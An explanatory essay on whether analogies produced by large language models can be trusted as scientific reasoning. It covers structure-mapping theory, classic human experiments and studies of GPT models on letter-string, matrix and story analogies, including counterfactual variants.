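# Can cross-domain analogies made by AI models be trusted as scientific reasoning?

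## What an analogy is and what trusting one means

An analogy is a comparison between two things that work alike in some respect, even if they look different. Scientists have long used analogies to begin understanding unfamiliar subjects. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, list the hydraulic model of the blood's circulation, the planetary model of the atom and the "billiard ball" model of gases among the major theories that grew from analogies. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1980), in *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science*, contrasts a successful analogy, which explained light through water waves, with a misleading one, which treated chemical processes as if they were life processes, such as putrefaction.

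Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now produce analogies between almost any two fields. If a user asks how an immune system resembles a computer network, the model gives a fluent answer in seconds. Whether that answer is scientific reasoning or only sounds like it depends on both how the models work and what any analogy must do to deserve belief. Psychologists developed much of the vocabulary for discussing analogies decades before language models existed.

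### Structure mapping

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) sets out perhaps the best-known account of analogy, structure-mapping theory, as a short list of rules. The source (Gentner's word is "base") is the more familiar domain, which supplies the knowledge, and the target is the domain someone is trying to understand.

Gentner pointed out that how much a source and target have in common is a poor guide to how good an analogy is. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, and they differ in size, but neither fact makes the analogy better or worse. Similarly, 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4, and just as well as 200 is to 400, although 3 has far more in common with 2 than with 200.

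The kind of feature matters more than the number. An attribute is a property of one thing, such as being yellow or hot. A relation connects two or more things, as "attracts" connects the sun and a planet. Relations can also connect other relations. In "the collision caused the ball to strike the wall", the word "caused" links two events, each of which is a relation between objects. Gentner calls such a link a higher-order relation. On her account, a person interprets an analogy by pairing the objects of the two domains (usually one to one), discarding their attributes, and trying to keep the relations between them, preferring relations that form a connected system.

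Her main example compares the atom to the solar system, an analogy that goes back to the physicist Ernest Rutherford's atomic model.

| Solar system (source) | Atom (target) | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Nucleus | Paired by role |
| Planet | Electron | Paired by role |
| The sun is yellow | None | Dropped, as an attribute |
| The sun and planet are some distance apart | The nucleus and electron are some distance apart | Kept |
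| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron | Kept |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | The nucleus is more massive than the electron | Kept |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus | Kept |
| The attraction causes the revolving | The attraction causes the revolving | Kept, as a higher-order relation |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | None | Dropped, although it is a relation |

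The last row is the interesting one. "Hotter than" has exactly the same form as "more massive than", so a rule of keeping relations and dropping attributes cannot explain why people carry one across and leave the other behind. Gentner's explanation is the systematicity principle: people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. In the solar system, distance, attraction, mass and revolution constrain one another. Weaken the attraction and the distance grows. Make the planet heavier than the sun and the sun would revolve around the planet. Gentner writes the dependencies as an equation,

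$F = G m_p m_s / R^2 = m_p a_p = m_s a_s$

where $F$ is the force of gravity, $G$ the gravitational constant, $m_p$ and $m_s$ the masses of planet and sun, $R$ the distance between them, and $a_p$ and $a_s$ their accelerations. Since the same force acts on both bodies, the lighter one accelerates more, and this is why the planet does the revolving. The atom's equation has the same shape, with electric charges in place of masses in the expression for the force. Temperature appears in neither, so "hotter than" has nothing to hold on to.

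The principle also works for everyday comparisons. Suppose someone explains a draughty house by saying that heat is like water, and the listener knows that a vessel of water has a lid on top and that water will flow out if somebody punctures the vessel. Either fact could be carried over to the house, but only the second is useful. That fact also contains a causal relation between smaller facts, so a person can use Gentner's rule to select it without knowing anything about heat.

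A comparison can also rest on attributes alone, as when someone says a sunflower looks like the sun. Gentner calls this a "mere appearance" match. Surface similarity is the broader term for a likeness in words, objects or attributes, whether or not the relations also match. Far analogies, at the other extreme, connect domains that share relations but few objects or words. Most of the cross-field proposals that people hope to get from language models are far analogies, like the one between the atom and the solar system.

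### One inference that holds and one that fails

An analogy is useful when the source contains something that the target is not known to contain. Carrying this over gives a candidate inference, a claim about the target that the reasoner still has to check.

A student may know that an atom has a heavy nucleus and a light electron that stays near it, but not what keeps the electron there. In the solar system, the sun's attraction keeps a planet from flying off. By replacing the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, the student can infer that the nucleus's attraction keeps the electron from escaping. This is correct, although the force is electrical, not gravitational.

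The same student might also reason that since planets travel in ellipses, electrons do too. The conclusion is false, because in quantum physics an electron in an atom has no definite path. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025), a survey of analogy research for computer scientists, gives elliptical orbits as an example of a feature that electrons lack.

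Nobody could tell this from the mapping alone. Unlike the sun's colour, the ellipse follows from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. That force is central to the system that systematicity favours, and the atom has a force of the same form. But electrons respond to forces differently from planets, which we can learn only by studying electrons. Systematicity describes well which inferences people draw, but it does little to guarantee that those inferences are true.

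Gentner deliberately left plausibility out of her rules for drawing inferences from an analogy, just as "Man bites dog" is as grammatical as "Dog bites man". She called whether to accept an inference "a separate matter". If the rules allowed only inferences that already seemed plausible, she argued, an analogy could never teach anyone anything new.

### Four steps

It helps to divide analogical work into four steps:

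- Retrieval: finding a source that might be relevant to the target.
- Mapping: pairing the objects and relations of source and target.
- Inference: carrying something known about the source over to the target.
- Evaluation: deciding whether the result is true and useful.

Researchers divide the process into different numbers of steps. Gentner's recent overview, *Analogy* (2025), has three and counts inference as part of mapping. Other lists have as many as six, with separate steps for adapting the inference to the target and for extracting a general pattern to use again. Petersen and colleagues point out that the steps can also overlap in time. But four steps are enough to locate most failures. At retrieval, for example, someone who starts from a planet and the sun might think of an electron and its nucleus, a satellite and the Earth, or even a self-centred person around whom the world supposedly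 revolves. All of these fit the relation "revolves around", and retrieval alone does not determine which would be helpful.

Gentner evaluates an analogy by checking that the mapping is structurally consistent and that the inference doesn't contradict what people already know about the target. If the reasoner has a goal, the inference should also bear on it. The inference that electrons have elliptical orbits is structurally consistent. It contradicts the facts about electrons, but only someone who knows those facts would reject it. This makes the test awkward, because scientists most want analogies when they don't yet know the facts about the target.

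### What people recall and what they judge sound

People are better at some of the four steps than at others. Gick and Holyoak showed this with a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour and a ray that could destroy it. At full strength the ray would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way in, and at low strength it would harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In one experiment, only 4 of 50 students thought of this unaided.

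Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up any large force but let small groups through, so he splits his army, sends one group down each road and has them all arrive at once. When the experimenters told students that the story might help, 76% proposed the converging rays, though some of their solutions were incomplete. The share was lower, at 49%, among students who read a version in which the general splits his army in the same way but to stage an impressive parade, so his problem no longer matches the doctor's.

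In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall, and then tried to solve the tumour problem. Of those given a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 out of 12 found the solution. Without the hint, 3 out of 15 did, and two of these gave only part of it and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups had remembered the fortress story about equally well. The hinted group's success suggests that the students could map the story onto the tumour problem without much trouble, but that most did not think to do so unprompted. The groups were small, though a gap this large is hard to put down to chance. When the experimenters left out the two irrelevant stories, 41% of students solved the problem without a hint.

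The same paper contains an early example of a bad analogy misleading people. In one version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The medical counterpart is to cut a passage or insert a tube through to the tumour, but the puzzle rules out operating. Of the students who read the tunnel story, 80% proposed this kind of solution, compared with 43% of the rest. The experimenters counted every suggestion, including those a student later rejected, so the figures reflect the story's influence on what students suggested, not how many believed the solution would work.

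Gick and Holyoak did not vary how closely the story resembled the puzzle on the surface, so their work leaves open what would have brought the story to mind. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) took up that question. In one of its stories, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses. She gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. About a week after reading a set of such stories, participants read new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Some of the new stories were analogies, such as one in which a small country survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells the attacker some of its computers and gets a promise of peace. Others were surface matches, such as one in which an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise not to attack eagles, and he later shoots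 her with a bolt that carries them.

In the first experiment, 30 students recalled the original story 78% of the time when given a surface match and 44% of the time when given an analogy. They then rated how soundly one could draw conclusions about one story from the other, on a scale of 1 to 5, and gave analogies a higher average rating (4.40) than surface matches (2.80). The instructions had warned against "superficial" resemblances, which could have biased the ratings, so the researchers removed the warning for the second experiment. They also recruited separate raters and added a fourth kind of story.

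| What the new story shared with the original | Original recalled | Soundness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, events and plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Events and plot (analogy) | 12% | 4.16 |
| Characters and events (surface match) | 53% | 2.70 |
| Events only | 9% | 2.58 |

A shared plot, meaning a shared pattern of causes, had almost no effect on recall, and similar characters had almost no effect on soundness. The correlation between the two measures was practically zero across all the story pairs. In a third experiment, stories that had little in common with the originals except similar characters and settings prompted more recall than true analogies did (17% versus 7%).

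Critics objected that memorising stories for a psychologist is unlike ordinary thinking, and people do come up with many more analogies when they have a case to argue. But they might be inventing those analogies instead of remembering them. Gentner describes a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino that avoided this problem by using popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that participants had already seen. When participants had to argue a point about a new situation, 70% used the film if the situation resembled it on the surface, and 30% if only the relations matched. Expertise in a field narrows this gap. The bias toward surface similarity seems to be real, but less severe than it appeared in the early studies.

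The researchers made up the stories in these experiments, so the "soundness" of an inference could not be checked against facts about the small country. The ratings show that people look to relations when both halves of a comparison are in front of them, but not how often conclusions drawn that way are true.

### Where a model's analogies could come from

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings and tasks with checkable results. They don't need to program in the rules of structure mapping at any stage.

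A model's training text contains many analogies that people have already made. The comparison between the atom and the solar system must appear in thousands of textbooks and web pages, and a model can repeat it as it would a proverb. The text also contains material for comparisons nobody has made. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, note that relational words recur in many contexts and so link domains that otherwise have little in common. Writers on blood vessels and writers on road traffic both use words like "flow" and "blockage", and a system that has learned how such words are used might be able to draw an analogy between the two fields by itself.

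A remembered analogy and a newly built one can look identical in writing. Models may also struggle at different steps than people do. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on text from every discipline could let models reach distant concepts without being prompted, which the students with the fortress story failed to do. If so, good sources would be easier to find, and more of the work would be in evaluating the analogies.

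### Three questions about trust

Someone who wonders whether to trust a model's analogy could have any of three questions in mind, and the answers need not agree.

If a model matches shared words or repeats what a textbook author worked out, instead of mapping relations itself, its success with familiar comparisons is a poor guide to how it will do with a new one. A single good answer cannot show whether the model maps relations. That takes experiments in which the familiar wording doesn't help.

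An analogy is accurate only if the relations it attributes to the target domain exist there. A model could pair up relations perfectly and still get this wrong. An analogy that a model has merely copied can also be accurate, since the nucleus attracts the electron whether or not the model copied the claim. Philosophers of science have proposed tests for accuracy, many of which depend on whether similar causes operate in both domains.

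Even a real correspondence supports some conclusions and not others. The analogy between the atom and the solar system, for example, correctly suggests that the nucleus attracts the electron, but wrongly suggests that the electron follows an ellipse. The tumour puzzle can be checked against medical practice. According to Gick and Holyoak, standard radiation therapy rotates the source around the patient so that the tumour is always at the focus, and the dose there builds up over time. The fortress story was right about converging from many directions, but the rays don't need to arrive at the same time, as the soldiers did. The treatment works because of how radiation accumulates in tissue, which no fact about armies could have established. A doctor who knew only the story would have had good reason to investigate converging rays, but hardly any reason to try them on a patient.

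## Three views of the analogies models make

Researchers tend to take one of three views of the analogies that language models produce. On the ability view, models have acquired a general capacity to reason by analogy. On the retrieval view, they do well when a problem resembles something in their training text and badly when it doesn't. On the testing view, the origin of an analogy hardly matters, because only a later test can show whether the analogy is right. The first two views contradict each other, at least in their pure forms, but the testing view is compatible with either.

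### The ability view

Much of the case for the ability view comes from one study, *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023). The researchers, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), gave four kinds of analogy problem to a 2022 version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and compared its answers with people's. Keith Holyoak had run the fortress and tumour experiments with Mary Gick four decades earlier.

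The researchers invented one kind of problem for the purpose, called Digit Matrices. It is modeled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the missing picture in a three-by-three grid of shapes, but it uses digits instead. In an easy one, the rows read 3 5 7, then 1 3 5, then 5 7 and a blank. The numbers rise by two along each row, so the answer is 9. In a harder one, each cell holds two digits, and the rows read 71 89 63, then 69 73 51, then 53 61 and a blank. The left-hand digits fall by one down each column, and the right-hand digits in each row are 1, 3 and 9 in some order, so the answer is 49. The solver has to find relations in the complete rows and apply them to the incomplete one, which is a simple form of structure mapping.

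| Task | Example | People in the comparison | GPT-3's odds of a right answer, relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit Matrices | 3 5 7, 1 3 5, 5 7 ? | 40 students | 1.88 when writing the answer, 6.27 when choosing from eight options |
| Letter strings | If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? | 57 students | 1.76 |
| Verbal analogies | Love is to hate as rich is to what? | Several groups | No single figure: as good or better on three sets of problems, slightly worse on a fourth |
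| Stories | Which of two stories is more analogous to a third? | 54 students | 0.37 |

A figure above 1 means GPT-3 did better than people. GPT-3 solved 80% of the matrix problems and the average student just under 60%, according to Ober's *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, the university's announcement of the study. The best student solved them all.

The researchers also found that GPT-3, like the students, had more trouble with rising and falling sequences than with constant ones, and more trouble when a problem combined several different rules. Across types of letter-string problem, its accuracy and the students' had a correlation of 0.7. It would be a little odd for a system using some trick unrelated to the relations to have trouble with the same problems as people. For the matrices, though, the correlation was only 0.39, which leaves plenty of room for differences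 between GPT-3 and the students.

GPT-3 did worst on the stories, which come closer than anything else in the study to the far analogies scientists would want from a model. The stories came from Gentner and colleagues' work with the hawk and the hunter. For each one, GPT-3 had to choose between two others with the same events, only one of which also had the same causes. It usually chose correctly when the characters resembled those in the original. When they were entirely different, as in the story about the small country and its computers, its choices were not reliably better than guessing, whereas the students' were. GPT-4, the next model, did better on both kinds of story.

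Given the tumour problem alone, GPT-3 suggested placing a radioactive source in or near the tumour, which is a real treatment but not the intended answer. After reading the fortress story, it proposed converging rays and correctly matched the general with the doctor and the army with the rays. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, it went back to its original answer, but it proposed converging rays again when they told it to consider the stories. Gick and Holyoak's students had needed the same hint.

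GPT-3 might have read about that experiment. In the supplement to an earlier version of *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu report that it could name the journal and year of the original study, and they advise caution for that reason. But it also found the converging rays after reading a much more obscure story, in which a lab assistant repairs a lightbulb with several weak ultrasound waves. The Digit Matrices could not have been in its training text because they did not exist yet.

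Webb and colleagues call the ability "emergent" because nobody set out to teach it. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text, including computer code, and to follow instructions. The researchers tested it "zero-shot", without any training on problems of that kind. Their explanation is that human language is full of analogies, so a system probably has to follow them to predict language well. They add that GPT-3's design may help. At each stage of processing, the network measures how similar every item in its input is to every other, and in many psychological theories of analogy, similarity also guides how people match objects. They leave open whether GPT-3 does anything like the mapping in Gentner's theory, and they call whatever it does "parasitic" on human intelligence because it learned from text that people wrote.

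The result doesn't depend on one company's model. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the work with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and confirmed the main effects for the Digit Matrices.

Defenders of the ability view attribute the failures to gaps in other skills. In one problem, originally for children, the task is to move gumballs into an out-of-reach bowl using items such as a cardboard tube and a walking cane. A story about a genie moving jewels between bottles offers a model for the solution. GPT-3 proposed elaborate contraptions that would not have worked, yet it could list the main correspondences between the two problems. The researchers concluded that it was bad at physics but not necessarily at analogy. Their reply to critics, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical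 reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025), makes the same argument about counting. The distinction is fair, and it applies to people too. But a defender could blame almost any failure on some missing skill, so the explanation should be tested by supplying the skill and seeing whether the failure goes away.

Even if its results are accepted, the study covers only part of what a scientist needs. The researchers nearly always gave GPT-3 both halves of the analogy, so they tested mapping and inference, but not whether it could find a source unprompted or decide whether a conclusion was true. Much of the material was also very abstract. *Semantic Structure-Mapping in LLM and Human Analogical Reasoning* (2024) criticises this line of research for largely neglecting analogies between meaningful words in favour of symbol puzzles.

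### The retrieval view

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has probably put the opposing case most bluntly. His *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes what models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns the exact record or nothing, a language model builds a likely continuation word by word from patterns across its training text, so it seldom reproduces a passage exactly and often writes sentences nobody has written before. On this account, new wording is no evidence of reasoning, and the same mixing and matching produces both the output people admire as creative and the output they complain is made up.

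This could apply, for example, to the analogy between an immune system and a computer network. Writers have compared the two for decades, which is why some malicious programs are called "viruses". A model could blend a few hundred of those comparisons into a new paragraph without itself mapping one system onto the other.

Some of the evidence comes from tasks other than analogy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collects several examples in her essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?*. In one study, models did arithmetic much better with numbers that were common in their training text than with rarer ones, whereas a general method of addition would work equally well with both. In an informal test, GPT-4 solved all ten programming problems published before the end of its training data and none of ten published afterwards. Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on planning problems. It solved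 about 30% of those about stacking blocks, and its performance collapsed when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions. Conventional planning software can solve the disguised problems without difficulty. For analogies, the nearest equivalent is to scramble the alphabet in letter-string problems. Both *Response* (2023), by Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and the research described in the Santa Fe Institute's *Large language models still lack general reasoning skills* found that GPT models struggled with changes of this kind.

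A model can also get answers right without having seen anything like the whole problem, by using a shortcut. A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer on a test without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. For example, "poor" appears near "rich" so often that a system could answer "love is to hate as rich is to what?" correctly while ignoring love and hate. Mitchell worries that shortcuts will fail without warning on problems where the pattern doesn't lead to the right answer. Cross-domain proposals in science are supposed to be problems of this kind, since nobody has written the answer down.

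In the most defensible form of the retrieval view, models retrieve stored methods as well as stored sentences. *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* quotes Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, as distinguishing between retrieving "program templates" for known tasks and adapting to real novelty. He thinks models can only retrieve unless they run inside a larger search process or keep learning as they work. This version is consistent with a lot of success. A model with a template for "replace the last item with the next one in its series" could turn "cold cool warm" into "cold cool hot" even if it had never met that puzzle. But such a template looks very like a relation that the model has abstracted from one domain and applied to another, which models can do according to the ability view. Some of the disagreement is about how general a template has to be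 before using it counts as reasoning.

Kambhampati wrote that nothing in the training of language models suggested they could do principled reasoning. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes how developers now put models through several stages of training designed to teach reasoning, starting with OpenAI's o1. This removes Kambhampati's premise, but it also means that an analogy from a current model is no longer good evidence that the ability emerged without anyone aiming at it. Kambhampati had already argued that extra training on a type of problem may only let a model solve such problems from memory. That is plausible for textbook exercises. It is less convincing when a model solves a problem nobody has solved before, though one can still say that all the pieces were in the training text.

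### Why a high score cannot settle it

Kambhampati compares the difficulty to an old interview question, "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidates who heard it had to think. Once the question appeared in preparation books, the same answer mostly showed that a candidate had read them. Both views also predict high scores on problems that resemble training text, so a high score on such problems cannot favour either.

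New problems help distinguish ability from retrieval, but people can disagree about what counts as new. Nobody had seen a Digit Matrix before Webb and colleagues at UCLA made some, but number sequences that rise by two are common, and computer code is full of regular patterns of symbols. The researchers tested four versions of GPT-3. One trained heavily on code did well on the matrices and letter strings but close to chance on the verbal analogies, while the original version, without that extra training, did relatively well on the verbal analogies. The researchers attributed the code model's success to its training on code. That fits the retrieval view, or at least suggests that what these models had acquired was less general than a single capacity for analogy. The best version did well on all of these tasks, which fits the ability view. Defenders of the retrieval view need a way to measure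 a problem's resemblance to training text before they see the result. Otherwise they can explain any success by saying that the training text must have contained something similar.

Matching people's scores doesn't show how a model solves the problems either. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) use the Digit Matrices to show that two systems can give similar answers while computing them quite differently, so a match in one model shows at most that such a match is possible. They recommend comparing models that differ in known ways, and disabling parts of a model to see whether its performance changes as a theory predicts. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, go further and class language models with aeroplanes, which fly without working like birds. This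 comparison counts against using the models to explain human thought, which is the use Donvito and Lieto are assessing. It matters less for trust, because aeroplanes do fly. A model could track relations by a method very unlike a person's and still deserve the credit that the ability view gives it, but users need to know whether that method still works on unfamiliar problems.

Mitchell's essay cites researchers who take a third view, that memorisation and reasoning are two ends of a continuum and models do some of each. The mixture could easily vary from one question to the next, in which case even a user with a correct general account of models would not know whether a particular answer came mainly from memorisation or from reasoning.

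### The testing view

How a model arrives at an analogy may not matter to whether the resulting idea should be accepted. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how somebody comes to think of an idea, from the context of justification, which is the grounds for accepting it. The standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. If benzene is a ring of six equivalent carbon atoms, then replacing one of its hydrogen atoms with chlorine can give only one compound, and replacing two can give exactly three. Chemists found those numbers, and they accepted the ring because of evidence like this, not because of the daydream.

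Gentner made a similar separation when she left plausibility out of her rules for drawing inferences. Someone who applies this separation to AI can accept everything Kambhampati says about retrieval and still welcome the analogies. A model that only blends other people's sentences might produce a true hypothesis, and an experiment would confirm it as readily as it would a scientist's.

Ross King, who led the development of the robot scientists Adam and Eve, comes close to this position. His survey, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), describes how Adam held competing hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to separate them, ran them with laboratory robots and used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis, however it had been produced. King thinks science suits AI partly because "nature is honest". Experiments can be noisy and hard to interpret, but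 nature isn't trying to deceive anyone. He also recalls Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, because both discussed the thickness of blood. No publication had linked the two directly. Swanson's method combined existing texts, and it still produced a hypothesis worth testing.

Kambhampati himself holds a version of the testing view. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues propose using models to generate candidate plans and separate, reliable software to check them. If a plan fails, the software sends it back with criticism and the model tries again. Only the checker guarantees that a plan is correct. Laboratories have since tested some scientific proposals from models in a similar way, with experiments as the checker.

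### When tests are slow, costly or missing

However, this arrangement needs a checker, which exists for plans to stack blocks. But if a proposal would take three years and a new laboratory to test, somebody has to decide whether to begin before anyone can check it, and the idea's origin may be one of the few things known about it at that stage.

Origin can matter even after a test, if the test is imperfect. Suppose a test passes 90% of correct ideas and 10% of wrong ones, and that a fraction $p$ of the ideas from some source are correct. The chance that an idea which passes is correct is then

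$\frac{0.9p}{0.9p + 0.1(1-p)}$

If half of the source's ideas are correct, passing the test raises the chance that an idea is correct to 90%. If only one in twenty is correct, passing the same test raises the chance to only 32%. Finding one correct idea also takes about 20 tests with the poorer source, compared with two with the better one. Neither difference would matter if the test were perfect and free, which is why the testing view works so well for computer-checked proofs and less well for theories about the causes of a disease.

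Kambhampati describes some ways people can overlook that nothing is reliably checking a model's answers. One happens when a person guides the model with repeated prompts. If the person already knows the answer, the model may only be guessing until the person stops objecting, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. If the person doesn't know the answer, nobody is checking. Another happens when people ask the model to criticise its own work. In his group's experiments with GPT-4-era models, this made the results worse because the models both approved wrong solutions and rejected right ones. He adds that such failures are easiest to miss in tasks like improving an essay, where there is no reliable way to show that the criticism was bad. Much cross-domain theorising is closer to essay writing than to tasks such as stacking blocks, where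 solutions can be checked reliably.

A supporter of the testing view can answer that none of this requires a theory of how models work, because we can count how many of a model's past proposals survived testing and use that success rate as $p$. This is sensible where the record is long and the new proposal resembles the old ones. But a success rate from chemistry is a guide to ecology only if whatever made the chemistry proposals good also applies in ecology. It might if the model can map relations in general, but probably doesn't if the model was drawing on an unusually rich chemical literature. So the dispute between the ability and retrieval views still matters where the record is short or the new proposal differs from the old ones.

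### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

- Do models still solve analogies when the material no longer resembles their training text?
- When a model gets an analogy right, has it found the right relations or only a pattern that happens to give the same answer?
- Can a resemblance between two fields count as evidence before anyone has tested what follows from it?
- Do enough of models' cross-domain proposals survive testing to repay the cost of the tests?
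- Can people or models pick out the weak proposals beforehand?

If the ability view is right, models should do almost as well on unfamiliar material as on familiar material, provided they have the other skills a problem requires, such as counting. Their explanations should usually include the relations that matter, and success in one field should carry over to others. The retrieval view implies that accuracy will fall as problems move away from the training text, even when the reasoning they require stays the same. It also implies that models will sometimes reach right answers for wrong reasons, and that their best cross-domain proposals will tend to be ones people have already partly made. The testing view predicts almost nothing about models. Its supporters expect only that two proposals with the same good test results will prove equally reliable, even if one came from careful mapping and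 the other from a coincidence of words.

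## Do models still solve analogies made of unfamiliar material?

The ability view and the retrieval view lead to different predictions about problems that need ordinary reasoning but use strange material. Researchers make these problems, called counterfactual variants, by changing an analogy that models already solve so that the same reasoning still works but the new version is unlikely to resemble anything in the training text. Similarly, if the knights and bishops are swapped at the start of a chess game, someone who understands chess can still plan ahead, but someone who has only memorised openings is soon lost.

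A model can score low on a variant even if the retrieval view is wrong. The change may have made the problem harder for everyone, so researchers give the same variants to people. The model may have misunderstood the new setting, so they also give it comprehension checks, which are simple questions about that setting. Or the change may demand an extra skill that has little to do with analogy. This possibility is the hardest to rule out, and much of the argument has been about it.

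Most of the models in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024. Developers have since replaced them, so the scores don't show how well current models perform. The experiments still matter because they show which kinds of change caused errors, and because nobody seems to have repeated most of them on newer models.

### One problem in two alphabets

The best-studied variants come from letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter proposed in the 1980s as a way to study analogy with very little background knowledge. These variants rearrange the alphabet and show the solver the new order. Hodel and West, for example, used an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z.

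Here is a simple problem in both alphabets.

| Step | Normal alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Read the example | a b c d becomes a b c e | x y l k becomes x y l w |
| Find what changed | The last letter, from d to e | The last letter, from k to w |
| Find the relation | e comes right after d | w comes right after k |
| Read the new string | i j k l | t n j r |
| Apply the relation | m comes right after l | q comes right after r |
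| Answer | i j k m | t n j q |

The two columns pose the same problem. The strings a b c d and x y l k both occupy places 1 to 4 in their alphabets, and i j k l and t n j r both occupy places 9 to 12. In the normal alphabet, a solver could produce the m just because it has often seen m follow j k l. Such familiarity doesn't help in the shuffled alphabet, where the solver has to find r in the list and read the next letter.

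Wrong answers can also show how someone approached the problem. Someone who answers t n j s has reverted to the normal alphabet, in which s follows r. Someone who answers t n j w has taken the example literally and changed the last letter to w. This fits the example, so it is not exactly a mistake, but most people prefer the answer that follows the problem's own alphabet, and researchers usually count only that one as correct.

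### Shuffled letters and symbols

Hodel and West made their problems slightly harder than the one in the table. In *Response*, the last letter moves two places instead of one, so x y l k becomes x y l b and t n j r becomes t n j a. They gave six types of problem to GPT-3 and to 121 undergraduates. On four of them, GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten right, while the students did about as well as they had on the original problems. GPT-3 held up only when removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled string, neither of which requires producing a letter that isn't already there. Hodel and West add that the lead researcher of the original study had expected people to find the variants much harder too.

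The most thorough set of variants comes from Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They first repeated three of the four parts of the original study by Webb, Holyoak and Lu and got broadly similar results. They then made 28 alphabets by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the normal one, and several more from non-letter symbols. They recruited 263 people online, who each attempted 14 problems, and gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 problems from the same set.

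Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest problems, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did almost equally well in every alphabet, while the models did worse in the altered ones and worst with symbols.

The contrast was weaker on harder problems. Lewis and Mitchell added complications, such as a new string that runs backwards or has every letter doubled. With one complication, people got 36% right and GPT-4 got 27%. With three, people got 26% and GPT-4 got 20%. People also did much worse with symbols than with letters once there was a complication. So the evidence that people, unlike these models, cope with unfamiliar material comes mostly from easy problems. Both people and models scored low on the harder ones, which left little room for the alphabet to make a difference.

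Lewis and Mitchell checked the models' comprehension with questions such as which letter comes after "a" in an alphabet that begins a u c. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly. It also named the previous one correctly 97% of the time when the reordering had moved one of the letters involved, and every time with symbols. GPT-3.5 was right 95% of the time for the next letter and 75% for the previous one. GPT-3 was right 82% of the time for the next letter, but Lewis and Mitchell lost access to it before they could ask about the previous one. GPT-4, at least, seems to have understood what "next" and "previous" meant in the new alphabets but still failed to apply them in the analogies.

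Lewis and Mitchell also read a sample of wrong answers. GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes continued a string in the normal alphabet even though the prompt contained the altered one, a mistake people rarely made. One would expect this mistake from a system whose training text biases it toward the familiar sequence.

### A moved blank and a swapped pair of stories

Lewis and Mitchell also changed two of the other tasks, because evidence from alphabets alone might reflect something peculiar to letters. In the Digit Matrices, the three-by-three grids of numbers on which GPT-3 had beaten students, the blank had always been in the bottom right corner. They moved it to a random cell. A rule such as "add two at each step" applies whichever cell is missing. In a separate variant, they kept the blank in the corner but replaced the digits with symbols, leaving out the problems that depend on numerical order.

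| Digit Matrices | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 70% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 79% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 79% | 48% |

The results in the symbols column are hard to explain with a simple version of the retrieval view. Grids of arbitrary symbols must be rarer in training text than grids of digits, but the models solved them almost as often. The models could evidently apply a pattern such as "the same three items appear in every row" to items they had seldom seen arranged that way.

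Moving the blank from the last cell of the grid lowered the models' accuracy by over 30 percentage points, while people did slightly better, if anything. GPT-4 could locate the blank, since it gave the right position in all nine of its comprehension checks (GPT-3.5 did so in six). One plausible explanation is that training on prediction teaches a model to continue text, which is enough to fill in the last cell but not one in the middle. If so, part of the original success depended on the puzzle's layout, even though the puzzle itself was new.

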